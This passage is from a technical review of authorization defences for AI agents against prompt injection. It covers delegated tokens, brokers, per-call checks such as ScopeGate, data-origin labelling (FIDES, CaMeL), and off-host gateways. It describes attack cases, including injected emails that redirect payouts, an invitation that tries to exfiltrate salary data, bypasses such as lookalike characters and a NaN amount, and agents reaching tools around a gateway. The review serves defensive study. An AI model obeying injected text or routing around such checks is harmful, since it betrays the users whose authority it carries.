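An issuer also makes auditing easier. It can record each exchange as it happens, including which agent asked, even if nobody uses the resulting token. A service that receives a Biscuit token can read the blocks of restrictions that earlier holders added, but the temporary keys used to sign them don't identify those holders. If investigators need to know who added a block, that agent has to sign it with a key that others can link to its identity.

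For a company like Ana's, where one login server is normally reachable, having the issuer narrow tokens seems the better default. Letting holders narrow them is more useful when agents work across companies or have to delegate without a connection.

Neither method deals automatically with an upstream agent that is compromised after it delegates. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate the authority an agent received, $D_i$, from what it may use at time $t$, $E_i(t)$, and require

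$$E_i(t) \subseteq D_i.$$

If the company discovers that the invoice agent was hijacked at 09:01, the sub-agent's token is still valid at 09:02, but a policy could suspend its access to payments for that task. A warning about the sub-agent could likewise trigger restrictions on the invoice agent's related work without affecting other tasks. Both responses depend on something else detecting the compromise and reporting it in time. Khan and Syed support their rules with worked examples.

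### The Agent Identity Protocol

Biscuit specifies a token but not how agents find each other's keys or send the token with a tool call. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) adds both in a design called the Agent Identity Protocol. A long-lived agent publishes its public keys at a web address, while a temporary sub-agent uses its public key as its name. For a single hop, AIP uses an ordinary signed JWT. For longer chains it uses Biscuit, and the token travels in an HTTP header or in a field of A2A, a protocol agents use to communicate with each other.

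The first block in an AIP chain sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations, which is three by default. Each later block names the agent delegating the work and the agent receiving it, narrows the limits and gives a reason for the handoff. The agent that finishes the work can add a block reporting its cost and a hash of the result, but by default nobody else verifies that report.

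The spending limit applies to each token separately, and AIP doesn't keep a running total, so an agent with a limit of 50 cents could give two sub-agents 50 cents each, and both tokens would be valid. Prakash leaves control of the total to the software that runs the agents.

Prakash ran each of six attacks 100 times. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, while a system without signatures rejected none. Plain JWTs stopped four of the attacks: use of a tool outside the token's scope, an expired token, a token signed with the wrong key and an altered token. They did not stop delegation beyond the maximum depth or delegation without a stated reason.

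The last two results are weak evidence of the formats' relative security, because plain JWTs have no rules about depth or reasons. The requirement for a reason is also easy to satisfy, since AIP checks only that the field isn't empty. A comparison with a full OAuth system would be more informative, and Prakash lists one as future work. None of the six attacks used a permitted tool for a harmful purpose, which AIP's tokens aren't meant to prevent.

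Each AIP delegation added 340 to 380 bytes to the token, and the Rust version verified a chain of five in about 0.75 milliseconds. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.75 seconds. These figures suggest that the cryptography itself is fast enough for agents, but they don't include delays between data centres because everything ran on one machine.

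AIP does little to support revocation. It relies on tokens that last less than an hour. An agent can publish a list of revoked keys, but neither reference implementation checks it.

### The broker in *Delegation Without Trust*

*Delegation Without Trust*, published in August 2026, makes the stricter assumption that an attacker controls everything the model outputs, and examines whether the agent can still exceed the authority it received. The paper derives eight requirements from this assumption and compares nine standards and token formats against them. The table lists those that, according to the paper, meet each requirement directly. OpenID Connect is a login standard built on OAuth.

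| Requirement | Met directly by |
|---|---|
| R1. Every hop's authority traces back to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| R2. Each delegation can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| R3. A credential works only for the workload it was issued to | SPIFFE/SPIRE, RFC 8705, DPoP |
| R4. Credentials are short-lived | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE/SPIRE, MCP |
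| R5. Keys and secrets rotate automatically | SPIFFE/SPIRE |
| R6. Revocation reaches enforcement points promptly | None |
| R7. A tamper-evident log ties each privileged action to a delegation chain | None |
| R8. Infrastructure outside the model makes the decision | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

None of the nine standards meets all eight requirements, and together they directly meet only six. Five standards get partial credit for revocation, and five for audit.

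The mapping is the authors' own reading of the specifications, which they invite others to check. Some entries are doubtful. The paper credits three standards with R8 but says that none of them mandates it. It gives MCP no credit for rotation or revocation in this mapping but partial credit for both in a separate assessment of agent frameworks. The broader finding that narrowing and sender-constraining come from different standards doesn't depend on those entries.

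To combine them, the paper proposes a broker between agents and their tools. In Ana's case it would work as follows.

1. The invoice agent and the finance sub-agent each prove a SPIFFE-style workload identity to the broker.

2. The broker issues the invoice agent a token based on Ana's login.

3. When the invoice agent delegates, it asks the broker for a new token. The broker checks that the invoice agent is the workload named in the old token. It then creates a short-lived one for the sub-agent with the same permissions or fewer.

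4. The sub-agent sends each tool call through the broker. The broker checks the token's signature, the caller's identity, whether anyone has revoked the token, and every caveat. It then records the delegation chain in a log.

5. If the company revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it.

The broker signs tokens with HMAC, as in macaroons, but only the broker has the secret, so agents can't narrow a token themselves. The design combines the append-only restrictions of macaroons with the issuer control of token exchange.

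In the tests, the broker blocked all four of the paper's threats (a confused deputy, a stolen token, privilege escalation and a compromised sub-agent), while a default system with one broad bearer token blocked none. The broker also resisted 11 direct attacks on its design, including attempts to strip a caveat, request a wider scope, delegate another agent's token and use the child of a revoked token. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. It still accepts a stolen token from an attacker who can also present the victim's workload identity, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

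The paper then measured how much a compromised sub-agent could do in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, each with 8,100 possible combinations of tools and resources. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions with the broad bearer token, but with the broker it could perform only those in the task it had received, an average of 1.5. On a laptop, a decision took about 2.6 microseconds and an exchange about 5.4, which is too short to include a trip across a network. A typical model call takes hundreds of milliseconds or more.

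These results show only that the code enforces the limits it is given. Random tokens almost never carry a valid HMAC, so rejecting 200,000 of them mostly tests for programming errors. The figure of 1.5 actions comes from the size of the simulated tasks. If a real task needs 400 permissions, a compromised sub-agent gets all 400. Deciding which permissions Ana's request needs is the hard part, and the simulation specified them in advance.

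That also limits the confused-deputy result. The broker can stop such an attack only if the token for the current task excludes the harmful action, so it wouldn't protect Ana when she asks the agent to update suppliers' accounts.

Panduranga Sai Varma Dantuluri and Jyotirmoy Sundi, who wrote the paper, work for VotalAI, which sells a security product for agents. They haven't released the broker, which is about 160 lines of Python, so others can't repeat the tests on the same code. They tested it in a synthetic environment with no live model and left connecting it to real agent frameworks for future work. They say VotalAI's product applies the same principles, but it limits authority through roles and attribute-based rules instead of macaroon-style tokens. Customers' use of the product is therefore not evidence that tokens that lose authority at each hop work in practice.

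### The reply from existing standards

Engineers who prefer to combine existing standards can accept most of this argument without adopting a new token format. An authorization server can ensure that no exchanged token has more authority than the one it replaces. It can also bind the new token to the sub-agent's certificate and make it expire after five minutes. The broker works in much the same way, so its results support mandatory narrowing of authority more than they support macaroons or Biscuit.

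Kasselman and colleagues present their draft partly as a way to find gaps in the standards, and a missing rule about narrowing would be a reasonable gap to fill. Companies already run OAuth servers and know how to operate them. By contrast, Madden's (2024) slides on macaroons list the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them and describe the most common library as quirky.

The two approaches can be combined. Birgisson and colleagues suggested structuring OAuth tokens as macaroons, and Madden describes caveats that use OAuth's own fields for scope, audience, expiry and key binding. If a caveat sets an earlier expiry than the original token's, the earlier time applies. An agent could restrict an OAuth token without contacting the authorization server, but every service that accepts the token would have to enforce the caveats or ask that server to do so.

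Prakash's criticism of the existing standards is partly wrong. He says token exchange leaves no record of the original authorization chain, but RFC 8693's nested `act` claims can record earlier actors. He also says the authorization section of Kasselman and colleagues' draft reads "TODO Security", but he was citing revision 00, from March 2026. The July revision gives detailed guidance on user consent, token exchange, transaction tokens and approval by phone.

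His objection about narrowing is stronger. In the OAuth methods that the July revision recommends, an authorization server issues the narrower token, so an agent that can't reach the server can't safely delegate part of its authority.

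## The case for checking each call in the agent framework

A narrowed token protects Ana when she asks for a summary, because it can leave out the right to change payout accounts. If she asks the agent to keep supplier details up to date, the token has to include that right, so her grant also permits a call containing the attacker's account number. Some researchers conclude that authorization must depend on the arguments of each call and the task behind it. At dispatch, the agent framework has the tool's name, the argument values, the conversation and usually the user's request. Later points on the call's path have all of these only if something passes them on.

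### Capability gating and per-call authorization

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, independent researcher David Mellafe Zuvic contrasts capability gating, which only selects the tools an agent can see, with per-call authorization. Per-call authorization decides, before each call runs, whether the agent may make that call with those argument values for that user.

His main example is close to Ana's case. A payment agent has a tool called `update_payout_account`, and the merchant's verified account is `acct_MERCHANT_001`. Injected text leads the model to call the tool with `acct_ATTACKER_999`. Capability gating allows the call because the agent is meant to have the tool. Frameworks also check each argument's type against a schema, but both account names are valid strings. Refusing the call requires comparing the value with a list of accounts the operator has verified.

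In Ana's company, capability gating can keep this tool from the invoice agent but not from the finance sub-agent, which needs it.

### What frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. He read their public code at fixed versions and looked for a check that runs between the model's output and the tool, examines the actual argument values, and refuses the call if the policy doesn't allow it or the check itself fails. All three offered capability gating, but none had such a check by default.

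LangGraph looks up the tool by the name the model supplied and runs it. Developers can attach callbacks, but these observe the call and can't be relied on to block it. Developers can also add a human approval step, which LangGraph doesn't include by default. LlamaIndex's dispatcher works in much the same way. Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit the available actions and restrict the API key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment the model chose. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may perform further checks.

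*Delegation Without Trust* reaches a similar conclusion about a partly different set of frameworks. The two papers use several methods that provide different kinds of evidence.

| Software | Source | How the source examined it | Default behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* | Read the code; ran LangChain with a scripted model output | No check on argument values |
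| LlamaIndex | *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* | Read the code; ran a companion demonstration | No check on argument values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* | Read the public code | No check on argument values |
| LangGraph | *Delegation Without Trust* | Ran it with a scripted agent | Out-of-scope calls ran |
| CrewAI | *Delegation Without Trust* | Inspected the code | No built-in confinement |
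| AutoGen | *Delegation Without Trust* | Inspected the code | No built-in confinement |
| MCP authorization | *Delegation Without Trust* | Read the July 2026 specification | Partial: limits where tokens work, but doesn't narrow authority at each hop |

In the LangChain demonstration, ordinary dispatch changed the payout account in a mock merchant system. Neither paper presents its findings as software vulnerabilities. The frameworks are not presented as authorization systems, and they leave authorization to the developer. The papers' agreement is therefore good evidence about the frameworks' defaults, but not about how many companies have added their own checks.

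### Attempts and executed calls

A scripted agent shows how a framework handles a bad call, but not how often a real model makes one. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a separate benchmark in which he tested 27 models with injected instructions that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, which he considers likely choices for high-volume work, attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models.

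These rates measure attempts rather than breaches. The tests ran in a sandbox and counted a success when the model issued the forbidden call or produced a planted marker. One author wrote all the scenarios, each of which lasted a single turn, and the comparison between the two groups has no confidence interval. Both groups included models with high rates, so price is a poor predictor of any particular model's rate. The wording of the attack also made a large difference. Mistral Large attempted 2.7% of forbidden actions after a crude instruction and 45.9% after one that seemed part of the task.

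Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how many such attempts turn into actions. He gave five small models 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. He saved the next call each model chose after reading the attacker's text, then replayed it under four authorization settings. One used a token with broad authority. The other three limited the agent to the actions and resources its task needed, through a scoped token, a scoped token with DPoP, or an OPA policy.

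The models produced 6,374 valid decisions, of which 2,054 were outside the task. With the broad token, 1,649 of those calls ran. The rest, about a fifth, failed for other reasons and would have done no harm even without a defence. Depending on the model, harmful calls ran in 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions with the broad token, and in none under the three limited settings.

Hagverdiyev replayed the same call each time, so the difference can't come from the model behaving better in one setting. The experiment shows that accurate limits work, including when the service enforces them outside the framework. But he wrote the permissions for every task by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how an operator would obtain accurate limits for thousands of different requests.

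### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own answer is ScopeGate, a small program that decides whether to allow each call, without using a language model. It applies five stages in order:

1. Scope. The tool must appear in the operator's policy.
2. Authorization. Each restricted argument must have a value on its allowed list. The attacker's account fails here.
3. Money ceiling. For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a set limit.
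4. Idempotency. Where the policy requires it, a call that changes something must come with a key supplied by trusted code. Services use such keys to recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, paying twice.
5. Default deny. ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

The policy must never come from a model's output. Injected text that changes the account number in a proposed call can't change a list of accounts that the operator loaded from elsewhere. If the model could add accounts to that list, the same text could corrupt both the call and the check. Mellafe Zuvic extends this rule to indirect routes and to policies prepared in advance, so a company couldn't use a list of accounts that another agent had compiled from suppliers' emails. The policy must also stay fixed during a conversation.

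He tried 48 ways to get an unauthorized call past ScopeGate, including lookalike letters, invisible characters, wrong data types and misspelled tool names. None worked on the current version, but they exposed a bug in an earlier one, which accepted a payment amount of NaN (a special value meaning "not a number"). A computer never treats NaN as greater than a number, so the test for whether the amount exceeded the limit didn't catch it. ScopeGate now requires the amount to be finite and within range.

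In another test, a language model played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. In the other 11 rounds, the model produced malformed output nine times and a legitimate call twice. In a separate test with two models, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. Ten calls are too few to show much about false refusals, because a check that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

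In Ana's case, a list of verified accounts would stop the attacker even if she had asked for supplier updates and was authorized to make them. But a supplier's genuine new account wouldn't be on the list until somebody verified it, so that person would really be deciding whether to accept the account. The list causes much less trouble for payments to existing suppliers, whose accounts seldom change.

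### Tracking where data came from

ScopeGate checks the account number but has no information that it came from an outsider's email. That information is available to the agent's runtime, which passes the email to the model and receives the call that follows. Information-flow control uses it by labeling data and carrying the labels through each step.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes this approach. As *Delegation Without Trust* describes it, CaMeL works out a plan from the user's trusted request, keeps the agent to that plan, and tags data with capabilities. An email can supply a value for a step but can't add a step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces CaMeL and a related system, FIDES, to a pattern Willison described in 2023, which keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans.

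Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people allowed to read all of them may read the result. Before a tool call runs, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. One such policy allows a consequential call only if

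$$\ell_{\text{tool}} \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = \text{trusted},$$

where $\ell_{\text{tool}}$ is the integrity label on the choice of tool, $\ell_1$ to $\ell_n$ are the labels on its arguments, and $\sqcup$ combines labels by the rule above.

If the invoice agent's model read the attacker's email directly, everything it produced afterwards would be untrusted. The policy would block the attack, but also any other consequential action the agent tried to take. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the email and write a summary into another variable. The planner can send Ana that summary without reading it.

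Sometimes the planner has to learn something from untrusted text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. An attacker may still make that answer wrong, but can't fit a new instruction into it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents perform office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES and its policy checks, three attacks met AgentDojo's criteria for success, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none had really succeeded. With the checks turned off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding the data was not enough by itself.

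The protection made the agent less useful. The share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% without a defence to 52.5% with FIDES and its checks, and the share of Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 47.6%. Some of the drop came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables, and OpenAI's o1 did better. But many of the banking failures were by design, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file that FIDES treated as untrusted.

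The test also made labelling easier than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from.

FIDES could help Ana where a task-limited token fails. If she asks the agent to update supplier details from her email, a policy can require the account number to come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in other fields, such as comments. The policy would block the attacker's number because of its origin, even though Ana has permission to make the change and the task calls for one. It would block a genuine supplier's number for the same reason until someone confirmed it. The trust label would also have to be passed to the finance sub-agent, but FIDES tracks labels only within one agent's loop.

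### Rules written for each task

Another weakness of a fixed policy is that it treats Ana's request for a summary the same as a request to update suppliers. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy for each task, based on the user's request and the list of tools. The policy specifies which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and ordinary code enforces it. For a summary of invoices, the policy would allow the agent only to read mail and invoices.

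The agent may discover later that it needs more. After a tool returns data, Progent's model can propose a new policy $P'$ to replace the current policy $P$. A solver, a program that can settle such logical questions exactly, checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

where $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows. If so, the new policy only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. The attacker's email might persuade the model to propose adding `update_payout_account`, but the solver would identify that as an expansion.

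This breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule against policies derived from a model. Shi and colleagues can reasonably reply that the first policy comes from a model that has seen no untrusted data, and that later policies can't add permissions without approval. Their design still depends on a narrow first policy and a careful approver. A solver can establish that a change grants no new permissions, but not that the original policy suited the task.

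Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on ASB, a benchmark with ten other agent scenarios, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues obtained these results with GPT-4o while automatically approving every policy expansion, to represent a careless user. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent read anything an attacker could control. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, and only 6% of policy changes were expansions.

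*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system meant to replace broad OAuth scopes. PAuth also derives permission from the task, but checks it at the services instead of in the agent. It sends the user's request to every service involved, and each service uses its own language model to translate the request into a formula for the call it should expect.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase expects a transfer to Citi for a quarter of that balance. Citi returns the balance in a signed "envelope" that records where the value came from, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi and asks the user about a payment of $101. The user doesn't have to approve the intermediate steps.

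In a benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built on AgentDojo, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. This result depends on each service's model translating the task correctly, and it assumes an unambiguous request that the user has reviewed carefully. Everyday requests are often vaguer than the banking example, and services would need to run language models they may not have.

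If Ana asked only for a summary, the payments service would need her confirmation before making any account change, because her request didn't call for one. If she asked the agent to use the account number in a supplier's latest email, PAuth might accept the attacker's number, because using it would faithfully carry out her request. FIDES could refuse it because the email was untrusted.

### Optional hooks and off-host checks

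A weakness of checking inside the framework, as the audits illustrate, is that a developer must add the check and a later update can remove it.

The check may also be compromised along with the agent. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, argues that an attacker who compromises an agent's process also compromises any permission system inside it. This is true if the attacker can run code in the process, but a prompt injection affects the model's output and doesn't by itself alter the framework's code. The danger is greatest for agents with a shell or permission to edit files, because an injected instruction could lead them to change their own configuration.

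One reply is to move the check elsewhere. Mellafe Zuvic proposes that ScopeGate could run in the application, in a sidecar or in a central gateway, but he tested it only in the application. Moving it seems feasible because ScopeGate needs little besides the tool's name, its arguments and the operator's policy, and a gateway can have all three. Every consequential call must still pass through ScopeGate for the protection to work.

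Kodathala built aiAuthZ to run on a separate host, where the agent has no credentials to read or change the policy.

1. The user signs each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random value that works only once.
2. The gateway verifies the signature and records that user as the session's active user.
3. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway with the identifier of the latest verified message.
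4. The gateway checks whether the user's role may use the tool, then whether the arguments meet its rules on file paths, web addresses and recipients, and finally whether the user has exceeded a rate limit.
5. It returns a decision and adds it to a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so that later changes are detectable.

A stranger in a shared chat can claim to be the owner, and the model may accept the claim, but the gateway identifies the sender by the signature. *Delegation Without Trust* points out that a policy engine can judge a call correctly and still authorize the wrong party if the credential was forged or stolen. aiAuthZ addresses this limit by authenticating the person's message, while the broker in that paper secures the credentials passed between agents.

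Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks drawn from a study of real agents' failures. Among the 14 models that completed the full set, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. aiAuthZ blocked every dangerous call the models made. This result was almost guaranteed because the test treated the caller as a non-owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners.

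The same study's comparison on nine incidents is more informative. aiAuthZ blocked all nine, while a version that checked arguments but not the user's identity blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the real owner was allowed to use. Kodathala wrote the simpler version himself to stand in for a competing design, so the result is better evidence for checking identity than for ranking the two products.

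On AgentDojo's banking tasks, aiAuthZ blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but no attack had succeeded in that test even without a defence. Kodathala attributes the blocking to a list of known payees, which any other policy layer could have used. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. Kodathala didn't compare aiAuthZ with CaMeL or Progent, so the results don't establish whether moving the check to another host improves security.

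Signed messages wouldn't protect Ana, because she really did send the request and the attacker's instruction takes effect under her authority. As Kodathala acknowledges, only the rules on arguments and rates can limit this kind of attack.

An off-host check is also easy to bypass by accident. In tests with two agent runtimes, Kodathala left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, and the models used those tools without contacting the gateway. He offers a program that looks for overlapping tools in the configuration, a network setup in which the agent can reach only the gateway, and a store that keeps credentials off the agent's machine. Progent's proxy version likewise misses built-in tools, though it requires no changes to the agent. The version that runs inside the framework can cover them.

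Tracking the origin of data is harder to move from the framework to a gateway. The framework could send its labels with each call, but then the gateway would have to trust the process it was supposed to check. PAuth's envelopes are one way to avoid this problem, because the service that produced a value signs the record of its origin and the agent can't rewrite it.

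## Which layer can stop which confused-deputy failure

Mesh policy, delegated tokens, per-call checks and data-origin tracking each block some misuses of an agent's authority but allow others. To compare them fairly, suppose Ana's company has set up all four properly. Its mesh allows only connections that a rule permits. Its tokens name Ana and the agent acting for her, and carry only the permissions her task needs. A check like ScopeGate compares each call's arguments with fixed lists when the agent framework dispatches the call. The agents' runtime labels each piece of data with its origin, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

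| Failure | Mesh policy | Delegated token | Per-call check | Data-origin tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief replays a stolen token from another host | Stops it, unless the service admits that host | Stops it if the token needs a private key | Misses it | Misses it |
| An agent calls a service it never needs | Stops it | Stops it if the service requires a token | Stops it if the call goes through the framework | Stops it only if untrusted text prompted the call |
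| A sub-agent writes under a read-only grant | Stops it only if the sub-agent never needs to write | Stops it | Stops it only if the check has the task's limits | Stops it if the label survived the handoff |
| A permitted tool gets an unauthorized account number | Misses it | Stops it only if the token names the account | Stops it | Stops it if the label survived the handoff |
| Permitted values serve the attacker's purpose | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Can stop it, but refuses genuine requests too |
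| Permitted calls add up to harm | Misses it | Needs a running total | Needs a record of earlier calls | Stops some forbidden flows of data |

If a thief replays the finance sub-agent's token from his own laptop, a dispatch check in the agent's framework can't stop the call because the call never passes through the framework. The mesh refuses it because the laptop has no company certificate. If he has taken over a workload that the payments service admits, only a token that requires the sub-agent's private key will stop him.

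The mesh is the most dependable way to block access to a service the agent never needs, because it covers raw connections from a shell as well as tool calls.

The read-only grant is harder for the mesh to enforce. The finance sub-agent's job includes changing payout accounts, but Ana's request for a summary gave it permission only to read. A mesh rule identifies the sub-agent but not the task, so a rule that allows Tuesday's account update also allows account changes during Monday's summary. A fixed per-call policy has the same weakness. The token is the best place for this limit because it can differ from task to task.

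A per-call check is better placed than a token to catch a wrong account number, because a token with permission to update suppliers allows any account number unless the issuer specified one. Wherever the check runs, it has to check the supplier and account number as a pair. If a company has 50 suppliers with one verified account each, checking the supplier and the account against separate lists allows 2,500 pairs, of which only 50 are correct. A dishonest supplier could then have another firm's payments sent to his own verified account.

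Suppose Ana asks the agent to pay approved invoices. A genuine supplier inflates an invoice and emails the agent that Ana's manager has approved it. The account is the supplier's own and the amount is under the ceiling, so the mesh, the token and the per-call check all allow the payment. Data-origin tracking can block it because the claim of approval came from an outsider's email, but it would also block the payment if the claim were true.

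So neither side of the dispute is right about all six failures. Infrastructure deals well with theft, stray connections and excess permissions. Stopping wrong values, false reasons and accumulated harm requires information about arguments, origins and history that certificates and ordinary tokens don't contain.

### Why the deputy's call looks legitimate

The payments service might seem entitled to some confidence in a call that arrives with a valid certificate and a valid token. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

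$$\frac{P(\text{injected}\mid\text{valid})}{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{valid})}=\frac{P(\text{valid}\mid\text{injected})}{P(\text{valid}\mid\text{genuine})}\times\frac{P(\text{injected})}{P(\text{genuine})}$$

When an attacker works through the real sub-agent and the token permits the action, an injected call has valid credentials as often as a genuine one, so the middle fraction is 1. If one account change in a thousand comes from an attacker, then one in a thousand of the changes with valid credentials still comes from an attacker. A token limited to Ana's task helps only because it blocks some injected calls that fall outside the task.

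*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the running workload, and the authority someone has delegated to the agent. The paper states that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content".

Surapani and colleagues consider an authenticated call that can't be traced to a person's request more dangerous than an unauthenticated one, because the authenticated call passes every formal check. Ana's case can be worse, because if the company uses token exchange correctly, the call can be traced to her and an investigator may conclude that she ordered the change.

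### What remains when every layer allows a call

Write $A_i$ for the set of calls that layer $i$ allows. A call that passes through all four layers runs only if it belongs to

$$A = A_{\text{mesh}} \cap A_{\text{token}} \cap A_{\text{call}} \cap A_{\text{origin}}.$$

If $H$ is the set of calls that would harm Ana, then $H \cap A$ is the set of harmful calls that the layers still allow. Adding another layer can't enlarge this set, and shrinks it only if the new layer refuses a harmful call that all the others allow.

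Suppose the invoice agent's company runs 12 services, each with 10 operations that can apply to any of 50 targets, such as a record or a recipient. That makes 6,000 possible calls.

- The mesh lets the agent reach mail, invoices and the supplier directory, which leaves 1,500.
- The token for Ana's summary permits three operations: reading a message, reading an invoice and sending a message. That leaves 150.
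- The per-call check limits outgoing messages to 10 colleagues in finance, which leaves 110.
- Once the agent has read outside mail, the data-origin policy lets it write only to Ana, which leaves 101.

The agent can still read 50 messages and 50 invoices and send Ana a message, and no layer checks what that message says. An attacker who controls the model could use it to tell Ana that a supplier has changed banks, and she might then update the account herself. Podala Narasimha lists misleading summaries among the risks that remain in his design, and says careful review, not infrastructure, has to catch them.

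Overlapping layers are useful even if they refuse the same calls, because one still works if an operator misconfigures the other. In Podala Narasimha's example, an attacker wants a shop's checkout service scaled to zero copies, which both the gateway and the Kubernetes server forbid. But the overlap doesn't help with harmful calls that both layers allow. Scaling to one copy could also take down a busy shop, and neither rule forbids it, so that decision falls to whoever approves the call.

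The intersection also assumes that the call passes through every layer. A tool in the agent's own process skips the mesh, and a thief with a token skips the framework. Across all the routes an attacker could take, the calls he can make are

$$R = \bigcup_{r}\ \bigcap_{i \in r} A_i,$$

where $r$ is a route and $i$ runs over the layers on it. One poorly guarded route can undo the work of the others.

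Legitimate calls have to pass through the same layers. If each of four layers wrongly rejected 2% of them, independently of the others, nearly 8% would fail.

### One refused request at different enforcement points

Surapani and colleagues trace one attack through a system that has the information needed to stop the attack. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the system records a grant that covers only reading that week's calendar. One invitation asks the assistant to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The runtime labels the invitation untrusted as it enters the model's context.

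The assistant then proposes to look up the salary. The enforcement point refuses because the HR service is outside the grant and untrusted text led to the call. It refuses the proposed email for similar reasons. Neither refusal requires any component to recognise the sentence in the invitation as an attack. The enforcement point logs each decision with the rule that matched, and the user can confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow it.

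The outcome changes if the check on the email sits somewhere else.

| Enforcement point | What it can use | What happens to the email |
|---|---|---|
| Guard beside the model | Tool name and arguments | It can block the email, but can't connect it to the invitation without the labels; a sub-agent may bypass it |
| Wrapper around the mail tool | The recipient's address | It can refuse all outside addresses, but can't tell this email from one the user wanted |
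| Gateway in front of the mail service | A valid token and the address | Without details of the delegation, it must refuse all outside mail or let this through |
| Guard in the agent's runtime | The grant, the labels and the earlier steps | It refuses for the right reason, but only if the call passes through it |
| The mail service | The request and its credentials | It can refuse a call that went around the runtime, if the credentials carry enough detail |

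The review also considers a sandbox, which restricts an agent's access to files, processes and the network. A sandbox can stop the assistant from deleting files but can't determine whether the user wanted an email sent. Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single position provides both a view of the whole workflow and control of the boundary, and they recommend checks at several positions.

This is a worked example, not an experiment, and the read-only task makes it fairly easy because the grant alone is enough to refuse both calls. If the user had asked the assistant to answer her invitations, sending mail would be part of the task, and the refusal would depend much more on the labels. Of the five, only the runtime guard would then have a good basis for refusing, unless it passed its labels on.

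### Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that some of the cases these rules can't settle will remain however good the model is. They use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether information should pass from one party to another depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information and the conditions for sharing it. They apply the same test to an agent's actions.

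An attacker then needs only a false statement that would make the action appropriate if true. One example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command, and whether the refund is appropriate depends on whether the head really approved it. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore real approvals.

Their theorem considers two situations in which the agent receives exactly the same information, including the results of any checks. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has invented the justification. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent acts on that information. It can't vary $p$ between the two situations, so

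$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{carries out the attack}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses the genuine request}} = 1.$$

At least one of these errors has a probability of one half or more. This holds even for a more capable model, because the information needed to tell the two situations apart is missing.

The proof is short, and the dispute is over how often such pairs of situations occur. The theorem is much narrower than the paper's title. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't establish that such pairs exist in every deployment, and that a trusted verifier which correctly reports whether the action is appropriate would remove the problem for that pair. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

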